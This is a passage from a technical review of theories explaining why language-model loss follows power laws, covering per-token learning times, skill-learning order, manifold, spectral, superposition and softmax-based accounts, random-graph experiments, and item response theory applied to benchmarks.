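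The loss on a single prediction may also follow a power law. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces slow improvement to the standard loss combined with softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the others, these two components alone can make the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3, without any spread in learning times.

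### Controls with known difficulty

Wang and colleagues avoid the circularity in their synthetic experiments by setting the difficulty of each example before training. In the arithmetic task described earlier, which used remainders after division by 23, they measured difficulty by the length of the expression, from 1 to 10. The model learned the short expressions first, so length, a property of the data, predicted the learning order without using the losses.

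In a second data set, the frequency of each length L was proportional to L^(−2), so about 65% of the examples had length 1 and 0.6% had length 10. The model again learned the shorter expressions first, and the shared pulse again reproduced the rate of improvement.

Wang and colleagues report that the reconstruction matched, but they don't report that the average loss now followed a power law instead of the nearly straight line seen with equal numbers of each length. Ten levels of difficulty would give only a short range in which to see a power law. The longer expressions were both harder and up to 100 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of frequency. The controls show that the mixture of examples affects the shape of the average curve, but they don't show that a power-law mixture produces a power-law loss.

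### Learning times across runs

A token's learning time would mean little if it changed completely each time the model was retrained. Wang and colleagues show example tokens whose losses dropped at similar points in three runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters, among other things. Chang, Tu and Bergen provide broader evidence in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each with a new seed and a new order of the training text, and followed the loss on a million tokens. Individual tokens often had sudden rises or falls in loss, and these were surprisingly consistent across runs. So the sudden changes during training are not all noise. Testing whether the same is true of the jumps between model sizes in the Pythia data would require repeated runs at each size.

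Changing the training mixture alters the learning order somewhat more. On the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues compared the model trained on equal numbers of expressions of each length with the one trained mostly on short expressions. Among 5,955 test examples that both models learned, the correlation between the two learning orders was 0.87. The two orders agreed less closely for examples learned late, which matter most for the tail.

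The learning times also helped with choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate text. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 with more of the top-ranked passages and fewer of the bottom-ranked ones, validation loss fell 11% faster.

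This result can't be an artifact of averaging, because measurements from one run predicted what would help in another. It is weaker evidence for sudden learning, because the same choice would make sense under any theory in which some passages are about to improve more than others. In a second version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues predicted each passage's future loss with a fitted power law instead of sigmoids, and training sped up by a similar factor of 1.12.

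In a more specific test on the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues resumed training at three points and gave extra weight to examples learned at a particular time in the reference run. Only examples that the model was about to learn helped much, so the useful examples shifted to ones learned later in the reference run as training progressed. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples learned long before to those about to be learned let the model reach a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times faster at the three points. The drops came earlier but did not become steeper. If every example improved steadily throughout training, we would not expect the useful examples to shift in this way.

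On real text, choosing data by learning time gives an 11% speed-up, equivalent to about 11% more compute. At b = 0.05, that lowers the reducible loss by only half a percent. The method shifts the curve, but these experiments give no evidence that it changes the exponent.

### Predicting learning times from the text

A spread of difficulty can explain the loss curve only if something other than the loss predicts which tokens are learned late. Token frequency is the obvious candidate because anyone can count it in advance. Wang and colleagues found that common tokens were learned earlier on average than rare ones. Chang and colleagues found the same in their five runs, and their models were also less likely to forget common tokens. Tokens that often follow the few words before them were learned even earlier.

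But token frequency isn't the same as skill frequency. The word "the" is common, but predicting it in a particular sentence may depend on knowing a rare idiom. Both studies therefore support the general idea that common things are learned first, but they don't test the specific frequencies that the quantization model requires.

Wang and colleagues also measured dependency length, the number of preceding tokens a model needs to reach 90% of its full-context performance. Tokens with longer dependencies were learned later, and the trend continued beyond 256 tokens. Books, papers and general web pages were learned first, and code last. Chang and colleagues found only a marginal effect of context length, but they measured how much text came before the token, not how much of it the model needed.

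These comparisons average over large groups of tokens, so they show that frequency and dependency length are related to learning time, but not how much of the spread either explains. The two are probably also related to each other, because any specific long-range pattern tends to be rare.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and derive an exponent from dependency length. The statistical association between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A model trained on P tokens can detect an association only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which is proportional to P^(−1/2). It therefore needs about n^(2β) training tokens before it can make use of text n tokens back. Meanwhile, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ) when one takes more of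 the preceding text into account. Combining the two gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In the threshold model's terms, each distance n has a data threshold of n^(2β), and the tail exponent is γ/(2β). The formula has no constants fitted to the scaling curve. It closely matched the slopes for two types of transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, and on Wikipedia articles. The theory also predicts how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they coincide, and the rescaled curves very nearly did.

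This is the best evidence here that a measurable property of text can determine the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues counted associations directly in the text, but they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, so the evidence isn't fully independent of those losses. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach, and they tested only two fairly small collections of text. If they are right, the relevant spread is in how much preceding text a model needs, and the exponent can be calculated without the frequencies of separate skills.

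### A common order of skills

People usually care more about abilities than individual tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked 91 small tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers built 38 of the tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as giving the "-ing" form of a verb and putting it in capital letters. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint (saved copy of the model) where accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold.

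Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the model families were trained on different data. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first. Changes of word form came later, followed by translation, and many of the chained tasks came near the end. The researchers call this shared order an implicit curriculum.

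Two details of the method affect how strong this result is. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so some of the correlation comes from models failing to learn the same tasks. The correlations also dropped substantially when the researchers defined learning as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best accuracy. They reasonably argue that a weak model can reach this threshold without being able to do the task, but the common order still depends on a particular definition of learning.

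Chained tasks mostly appeared after their components, as expected if skills have prerequisites. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than either component. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. All three involved finding the first letter of a word. Such exceptions are some evidence against a strict hierarchy of skills, although a model may not solve a chained task in the steps its designers intended.

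The researchers also predicted the learning curves of held-out chained tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity while it answered correctly and combined the known curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method is limited as a forecast because it needs a model that can already do the task.

The threshold for learning these skills depends partly on what the model has already learned. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. On 17 of the same tasks, the model reached 80% average accuracy after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model that had skipped the logic. Both models saw the same kind of ordinary text, so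 how often each skill appears in it can't explain the difference.

The loss barely reflected this change. The final perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 11.07 with the logic training and 11.18 without it, while average accuracy was 87.4% and 77.3%. A third model, which Cheng and colleagues first trained on artificial languages built from nested brackets, also finished at 11.07 but reached only 80.3% accuracy. They ran each full-length condition only once and kept only tasks on which at least one of the specially prepared models reached 80%, so the exact gaps may not hold for other runs or tasks. But if two models can have the same loss and differ by seven points in accuracy on simple tasks, the spread of learning times across tokens does not reliably predict when particular abilities will appear.

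## Scaling exponents derived from other causes

Theories of skill frequency assume a power law in the data and derive the loss's power law from it. Other theories start from geometry, limited width or the loss function itself, and some of them need no spread of difficulty in the data. If one of those is right, steeply diminishing returns could persist even if every skill were equally common and equally hard.

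### Which exponent needs explaining

The exponents that a theory must match depend on how researchers treat the loss floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted published results. For the Pythia models, including a floor nearly doubled the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues had measured without one. For DeepMind's Chinchilla data, the fits gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters, 0.37 for data and between 0.16 and 0.18 for compute. OpenAI, which assumed a floor of zero, reported 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050 for the same three quantities.

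With a compute exponent of 0.16 to 0.18, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 to 80 times the compute. Ord's factor of a million is for halving the whole loss, including the part no model can remove. A theory of the reducible loss should therefore predict the larger exponents of 0.16 to 0.18.

### Resolution on a data manifold

A photograph has millions of pixels, but the pictures people take vary in far fewer ways. Such data lie near a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images. The manifold's intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions along it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats a trained network as a function fitted on this surface.

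A model with N parameters can divide the d-dimensional surface into roughly N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide. A linear fit inside a cell leaves an error proportional to the square of the cell's width. Squared loss squares that error, so the loss falls as the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d). Zhao and Ren show that cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, scales the same way as long as no predicted probability gets too close to zero.

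Halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is a factor of 2 at d = 4 and 1,024 at d = 40. OpenAI's parameter exponent would imply about 53 dimensions, and the refitted Chinchilla exponent about 11. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on small networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks, where they could vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

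This argument doesn't start from a power law, and it doesn't require some regions of the surface to be harder than others, because all the cells shrink together. The argument is less convincing for text because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

### Power-law spectra

A related family of theories studies models that keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Kernel methods and random-feature models are of this kind. Their inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and the eigenvalues of the data's covariance measure how much. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−a). With a squared loss, gradient descent removes the error in each direction exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the i-th direction takes a time proportional to i^a. If each direction also contributes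 to the loss in proportion to its eigenvalue, then

remaining loss ∝ t^(−(a−1)/a)

When a = α + 1, this exponent equals α/(α+1), the exponent for skills learned in order of frequency. Each direction has its own learning time, and these times follow a power law, so this is also a spread of difficulty.

The manifold theory can take this form too. Zhao and Ren show that a standard type of covariance on a smooth d-dimensional surface has power-law eigenvalues, which fall more slowly when d is larger. The directions with small eigenvalues are the fine details, which a model learns after the coarse structure, so difficulty varies between levels of detail instead of between regions.

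Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, separate this "resolution-limited" scaling from "variance-limited" scaling, which appears whenever random error averages out as data or width grows. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls power laws with an exponent of 1 trivial, and traces the others to power laws in the inputs and in the function the model must learn. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, likewise start from a power-law spectrum, whose length depends on the smaller of the number of features and the number of training examples. A follow-up, *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024), calls power-law data a necessary condition.

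Bahri and colleagues also found that using different images or adding noise strongly affected the exponents, while merging the image labels into broader classes had no effect. Telling animals from vehicles is presumably easier than naming the species, so this suggests that the exponent depends more on structure in the inputs than on how hard they are to classify.

### From word frequencies to a capacity limit

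Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, apply the same mathematics to a simple language model, the bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. They give every word in the vocabulary a random vector of N numbers, and the model learns only how to turn those vectors into predictions. They compare the best model of this kind with the best unrestricted bigram model. With plenty of text, the gap between the two comes only from the limited width N.

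If word i has frequency p_i, the gap as a share of its value at zero width is N · ν, where ν solves

N = Σ p_i / (p_i + ν)

The number ν acts as a soft cutoff. The model captures most of what follows words more common than ν and little of what follows rarer ones. For frequencies proportional to i^(−a), there are three cases:

- **a above 1.** The gap falls as N^(−(a−1)), which matches the quantization model's exponent for parameters.
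- **a equal to 1.** Each doubling of the width removes roughly the same amount, as under a log-uniform spread. With 50,000 words, the equation gives a gap of 50% at width 1,000, 42% at 2,000 and 34% at 4,000.
- **a below 1.** In a very large vocabulary, the gap hardly shrinks until the width is comparable to the number of words.

Enoch and Dohmatob measured a = 0.94 on both WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, and the gaps closely matched the theory. Real word frequencies therefore limit what a narrow bigram model can learn, but they don't produce a power law in width. Theories of skill frequency require a > 1, so words can't simply stand in for skills in them.

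*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives limits that apply to any learner. If the frequency of the k-th most common word falls as k^(−1/h), with h below 1, then the number of distinct words in a text of t tokens grows as t^h, which is Heaps' law. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, the information in a text similarly includes a part that grows as t^h, in addition to a part proportional to t.

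Dębowski derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Heaps' law by assuming that text behaves like a list of references to unchanging facts. Each token picks a numbered fact and states it. A fact is surprising the first time and predictable afterwards, so the rate of surprise follows the rate at which new facts appear. A learner that has seen t tokens can't know facts that haven't appeared in them, so its reducible loss falls no faster than t^(−(1−h)). A similar argument about memory shows that the parameter exponent is at most (1−h)/h.

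With h = 1/(α+1), these limits equal the quantization model's exponents for data and parameters. Text compression usually gives an estimate of about 0.8 for h, which puts the limits at 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. OpenAI's exponents are below both limits, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents are above both. So either compression programs overestimate h, perhaps because they miss patterns that language models find, or one of the assumptions fails for real text.

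### Predicting the data exponent from language statistics

Cagnetta and colleagues also start from text, but they measure how its structure changes with distance. In their formula for the data exponent given earlier, γ/(2β), the exponent β describes how fast associations between tokens weaken with distance, and γ describes how fast the uncertainty about the next token (the conditional entropy) approaches its minimum as a predictor sees more of the preceding text.

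β is measured from a table of how much more often each token follows each other token at distance n than chance would predict. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. With P training tokens, this pattern stands out from sampling noise only up to a distance n*, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).

A model's loss then has two parts. One is the uncertainty that a perfect predictor would still have if given only the previous n* tokens. The other is the excess loss from the model's imperfect use of those tokens. The formula holds if the excess shrinks faster than the uncertainty.

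Two power laws go in, and both come from measurements made before anyone fits the scaling curve.

| Text | Entropy exponent γ | Correlation exponent β | Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | Data multiple to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 140 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 20%.

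To check the prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues took the lowest loss at each amount of data across models with different context lengths. They fitted a slope to the first few of these points, then refitted it as they added more. The slope's 95% interval still overlapped the prediction with all 8 points included on WikiText, and with up to 10 of the 12 on TinyStories. They also tested the assumption that the excess shrinks faster. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the model's remaining error fell faster than the predicted exponent implies in every case. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would improve more slowly.

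The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses the first. The two predicted exponents differ by only about one and a half times their combined uncertainty. The theory gets the size of the exponent right, but two cases with such similar predictions are a weak test of whether the exponent changes with the text.

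### Features that share dimensions

A language model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors of a few thousand numbers, so it can't give each one a separate dimension. Instead, it can use superposition, in which features have overlapping directions and interfere slightly with one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies the effect of superposition with a small model that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. Each feature is active with its own frequency, and a training setting controls how much superposition the model uses.

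With weak superposition, the model represents the most common features cleanly and omits the rest. The loss is the combined frequency of the omitted features. If frequencies fall as i^(−a), the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)), as in the quantization model. When frequencies followed a different curve, the loss didn't follow a power law.

With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between these directions. When there are many more directions than the model's m dimensions, even the best arrangement has typical squared overlaps of about 1/m. The loss then falls as 1/m whether feature frequencies decline exponentially, linearly or as a power law, unless they are very uneven. For power-law frequencies with exponent a, the measured exponent of the loss was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it starts to depend on the data when a exceeds 1.5.

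Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Squared overlaps between the output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the loss fell with width at an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, parameters grow as about the 2.5th power of width, so a loss that falls as 1/m would fall with parameter count at an exponent of 0.40, compared with the measured value of 0.35.

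The overlap result is weak evidence, since random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss result is stronger, but large models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the theory covers only width. Liu, Liu and Gore have to assume that the error from limited depth falls at a similar rate. If they are right, a wider model represents all features a little more accurately, which contradicts the idea that each increase in size lets a model learn a further set of skills.

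### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires power-law data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks on an Erdős–Rényi graph, here a network of 8,192 nodes in which every pair had the same chance of being linked. All nodes occur about equally often in these walks, and correlations along a walk fade exponentially, so the data contain no power law.

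The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves had mean squared errors about 7 times larger for parameters and 24 times larger for data. An exponential is a weak baseline, so these comparisons don't rule out other gradual curves.

The scaling with data is less surprising than it looks. Simply counting how often each node follows each other node would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D after D tokens, because random error averages out. This is the trivial scaling described earlier, and the transformer improved somewhat more slowly. The parameter exponent has no such simple explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to optimise, or that power laws develop in a model's internal activity even when the data have none.

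They also made the data gradually more like language:

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, all links equally likely | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs with frequencies taken from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Replacing equal frequencies with those of real word pairs, which roughly follow a broken power law, barely changes the parameter exponent. The exponent falls by almost half once the text has structure beyond neighbouring words. This is evidence against word frequency as the main cause of small parameter exponents, and it fits more easily with theories in which difficulty comes from context or chains of dependencies.

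The random-graph exponents are also too large to explain steeply diminishing returns. Combining them by the usual rule gives a compute exponent of 0.43, so halving the reducible loss takes about 5 times the compute. The exponents are also sensitive to the experimental setup. Both were about 0.67 on a graph with 1,000 nodes, and the results depended on careful searches over training settings. The researchers note that perfect optimisation at every size might remove the power law in parameters.

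### The one-third time law

Liu and colleagues, the superposition team joined by Cengiz Pehlevan, attribute slow improvement during training to softmax and the standard loss. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^score, so giving one token a probability near 1 requires a large gap between its score and the others. Once most predictions are right, the gradient that widens these gaps becomes very small.

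Their simplest model is a single layer that learns to copy the probabilities of a fixed teacher. In experiments, the student's weights soon pointed in the right directions and then mainly grew. Let s be the scale of its scores, and assume that the teacher's scale is much larger. The calculation is short:

- The loss is proportional to 1/s.
- The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with s, so it is proportional to 1/s².
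- If s grows at that rate, s³ grows in proportion to training time t, and s grows as t^(1/3).
- The loss therefore falls as t^(−1/3).

The first step holds because most inputs have one score clearly above the rest, and their error becomes negligible as s grows. The remaining error comes from inputs where the two highest scores nearly tie. If those scores differ by g at s = 1, the input stays uncertain until s reaches about 1/g. If near-ties of all sizes are about equally common, the share of uncertain inputs is therefore proportional to 1/s.

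This means the law can be interpreted in terms of thresholds. An input with gap g has a learning time of about g^(−3), so the share of inputs with learning times above t falls as t^(−1/3). The tail exponent κ is therefore 1/3, although nobody put a power law into the data. Similarly, for repeated attempts, any finite, non-zero density at a success rate of zero gives an exponent of exactly 1. Inputs still differ in difficulty under the one-third law, but the differences come from near-ties, which almost any set of inputs will contain.

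Liu and colleagues tested whether the exponent depends on a power law in the data. They gave the teacher's weights power-law spectra with exponents from 0 to 2 and, in a separate experiment, varied the spectrum of the inputs. In both experiments, the loss still fell with an exponent of 1/3. They then removed softmax and trained the same layer with a squared loss. A flat input spectrum then gave exponential improvement, and a spectrum with an exponent of 2 gave a power law with an exponent of about 1/2, as the theory of kernel spectra predicts. So the data's spectrum determined how the loss fell under a squared loss but not under softmax.

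For language models, they evaluated copies of Pythia saved at different points in training. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates used so far and fitted a power law plus a constant for each model. The later part of training gave exponents very close to 1/3, and OLMo models behaved similarly. The scale of the scores also grew at about the predicted rate at first, but it stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same pace. The researchers attribute this later progress to changes in the directions of the weights, which the equations they solved don't cover.

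Michaud and colleagues had found exponents of only 0.037 to 0.06 for training steps in the same Pythia models. Much of the difference probably comes from the added constant, which absorbs both the loss floor and the loss due to limited model size. It could also absorb the loss from rare skills, which falls so slowly that it has barely begun to drop within one training run.

The boundary-layer model of many separate classification problems, discussed earlier, suggests when a long tail of rare problems would matter. Its total error falls with an exponent of 1/3 or α/(α+1), whichever is smaller, so rare problems dominate when α is below 0.5. The main toy model of Liu and colleagues has only 32 input directions, so it has no long tail of rare things left to learn.

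### Changing the data's tail

| Explanation | What goes in | Exponent that comes out | Power law assumed? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold (Sharma and Kaplan) | Intrinsic dimension d | Parameters: 4/d | No | Student networks with known d |
| Kernel spectra (linear layer of Liu and colleagues) | Eigenvalues falling as i^(−a) | Time: (a − 1)/a | Yes | One linear layer with varied input spectra |
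| Narrow bigram model (Enoch and Dohmatob) | Word frequencies falling as i^(−a) | Width: a − 1 if a is above 1 | Yes | Two collections of text |
| Zipf's and Heaps' laws (Dębowski) | Word frequencies falling as k^(−1/h) | Data: at most 1 − h | Yes | Mathematical proof only |
| Language statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Decay of correlations (β) and entropy (γ) | Data: γ/(2β) | Yes, from measurements | TinyStories and WikiText |
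| Strong superposition (Liu, Liu and Gore) | Many more features than dimensions | Width: about 1 | No | Toy model and four model families |
| Random graphs (Barkeshli and colleagues) | Equally likely links | Parameters: 1.03; data: 0.75 | No | Two-layer transformers |
| One-third law (Liu and colleagues) | Softmax and near-certain targets | Time: 1/3 | No | Toy models, Pythia and OLMo |

Kernel spectra, the bigram model, Dębowski's chain and the language statistics are compatible with a spread of difficulty. They differ in whether a model has to learn directions, words, facts or distances. The manifold theory is also compatible if levels of detail count as tasks. Strong superposition is the clearest contradiction. The random graphs show that a transformer's loss can follow a power law when the data have no heavy tail.

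The explanations that don't assume power-law data can also explain the size of the compute exponent. Superposition gives an exponent of about 0.40 for parameters, and the one-third law gives 0.33 for training time. If the two errors add, the compute exponent is 0.18, at the upper end of the refitted Chinchilla range. But the quantization model gives 0.17 if α is 0.41, so we can't choose between these explanations from the exponent alone.

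An experiment could distinguish these mechanisms by training transformers of the same design on artificial data with a very long list of skills, changing only α, which sets how quickly the skills' frequencies fall off. If α rises from 0.2 to 1, the quantization model predicts that the data exponent will rise from 0.17 to 0.5. The one-third law alone predicts 0.33 throughout. If both mechanisms operate, the exponent should rise from 0.17 and stop at 0.33.

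Varying the width with plentiful data would test superposition in the same way. For α between 0.2 and 0.5, the width exponent should equal α if models learn skills one after another, and stay near 1 if all features share the dimensions. The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues are a convenient starting point because the experimenter chooses how often each link occurs. They tried one intermediate setting, in which the frequencies were uneven but did not follow a power law, and the data exponent stayed at 0.74. They left a full sweep through power-law frequencies to future work.

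## Item response theory: estimating difficulty from benchmark answers

Researchers can set the difficulty of each task in artificial data, but on benchmarks for real language models they have to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers. Examiners of human candidates have long done this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain right and wrong answers by the test taker's ability and the properties of each question. For AI, IRT could show how far apart the questions are in difficulty and how gradually language models come to answer each one correctly, which a curve of average performance leaves out.

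### The one- and two-parameter models

The one-parameter logistic model (1PL) gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. The probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

A test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination d for each question:

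P = σ(d · (θ − z))

One unit of ability now multiplies the odds by e^d. Here are three invented models and four invented questions:

| Model | Easy (z = −1, d = 1) | Medium (z = 1, d = 1) | Hard (z = 3, d = 1) | Hard and sharp (z = 3, d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Middle, θ = 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Large, θ = 3 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 50% |

The last two questions are equally difficult, but the middle model almost never answers the sharp one correctly, while the large model does so half the time.

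Researchers have only a table of answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. They look for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most likely. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. In the 2PL, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Researchers often fix the zero point and the unit by giving abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

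Questions that a model answers correctly about half the time provide the most information about its ability. Each question contributes d² · P · (1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Fifty well-chosen questions with d = 1 therefore give a standard error of about 0.28 units. *Enough Is Enough* points out that this sum is valid only if ability alone explains why results on different questions are correlated, which is not the case in real benchmark data.

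### Ability rises with the logarithm of compute

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used an existing collection of language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Counting the copies saved during training, the collection had 6,612 checkpoints. The paper used answers from all the checkpoints to 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

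Their main method uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option, not just whether it picks that option. This captures progress that right-or-wrong scoring misses, such as a rise from 5% to 20% on a question the model still gets wrong. In simulations with data generated from the 1PL, probabilities from two test takers were enough to recover the difficulties accurately, whereas right-or-wrong answers from at least 64 test takers were needed.

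On all ten benchmarks, estimated ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = s · ln C + b

Here s is the ability gained each time compute grows 2.7-fold, and b is a constant for a given benchmark and training mixture (not the scaling exponent of earlier sections). The lines use only the finished model of each size, so each line has at most 14 points.

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores from the loss, so predicted accuracy stops improving once the loss is near its minimum. If ability instead keeps rising with log compute, models will eventually answer every question correctly. The largest models here had a billion parameters, so we can't tell from this data which forecast is right at the scale of current systems.

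Truong and colleagues' practical aim was to predict which training mixture would give the best billion-parameter model, using only smaller models. They calibrated the questions using models trained on five mixtures, then estimated the ability of models trained on the other 20 from 50 questions per benchmark, or 500 of the 37,682 in total. Their predictions matched the best conventional method on three benchmarks and beat it on four. They found no useful trend on the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

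Ability estimated from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted the scaling curve on the harder ARC-Challenge. Abilities estimated from the two tests had a correlation of 0.99.

### From item difficulty to compute thresholds

The straight line makes it possible to express difficulty in compute. A model has an even chance on a question when θ = z, which happens at

T = e^((z − b)/s)

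Equal steps in difficulty become equal multiples of compute. If s is 0.43, for example, one more unit of difficulty raises the threshold tenfold.

Suppose that the hardest questions thin out exponentially, so that the share with difficulty above z is proportional to e^(−λz). The share with thresholds above C is the share with difficulty above s · ln C + b, which is proportional to C^(−sλ). An exponential tail of difficulty therefore gives a power-law tail of thresholds, with tail exponent

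κ = sλ

The analysis so far assumes that a model always fails a question below its compute threshold and always answers it correctly above. Under the 2PL, the failure rate on a question instead falls gradually, as (C/T)^(−sd) once compute is well above the threshold. The earlier formula with two competing exponents then applies with β = sd, so the spread of difficulty determines the long-run exponent only if λ is smaller than d. If discrimination varies across questions, even a few with d below λ will eventually account for most of the failures.

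If difficulty follows a normal distribution, the thresholds are lognormal and have no power-law tail. The table compares normal and logistic distributions of difficulty, assuming that ten times the compute adds one unit of ability. Both have a standard deviation of 1, but the logistic has an exponential tail with λ = 1.81.

| Ability θ | Relative compute | Failures: normal spread, sharp thresholds | Failures: logistic spread, sharp thresholds | Failures: normal spread, gradual questions (d = 1) |
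|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 16% | 14% | 30% |
| 2 | 100 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 16% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 3% |

With sharp thresholds, the two distributions give almost the same results until only 2% or 3% of questions are left unsolved, and then the results diverge quickly. Telling the distributions apart requires good data on the hardest 1% of questions.

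The last column approaches a power law even though the difficulties have no heavy tail. In the 1PL, the odds of success on every question are a power of compute, so the failure rate on each question eventually falls as a power law. Any 1PL or 2PL model fitted to a fixed set of questions will therefore forecast power-law returns at high compute, which means such a forecast is not evidence for a spread of difficulty.

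The same formulas link training to repeated attempts. On a very hard question, the chance of success in one attempt is about e^(−d(z − θ)), so an exponential tail of difficulty also makes the pass@k failure rate fall as a power law in k, with exponent λ/d. The condition that λ is smaller than d puts this exponent below 1, and all the exponents fitted to Pythia on competition mathematics were also below 1. If IRT describes those problems, the spread of difficulty should also determine the long-run returns to training on them.

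IRT also predicts that more ability should lower the pass@k curve without changing its exponent, but Pythia's fitted exponents rose with model size. This only hints at a problem, because the fitted exponents may not equal the tail exponents.

### What the fitted difficulties look like

Truong and colleagues report that the standard deviation of difficulty is 0.19 for BoolQ, 0.29 for HellaSwag and 0.55 for ARC-Challenge. They attribute the failures on BoolQ and HellaSwag to their narrow spreads, because questions of nearly equal difficulty and discrimination provide little information about differences in ability.

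These spreads are small compared with how gradually the 2PL's own curve rises. One question's transition has a standard deviation of 1.81/d, where d is the question's discrimination. The researchers centred their simulations on d = 1, which makes this standard deviation more than three times the spread on ARC-Challenge. Discrimination would have to be above 3.3 for differences between questions to contribute more to the slow rise in scores than gradual improvement on each question does. The comparison is rough, because these curves describe the probability of the correct option, which rises more gradually than accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that a wide spread of difficulty explains slow progress on these tests.

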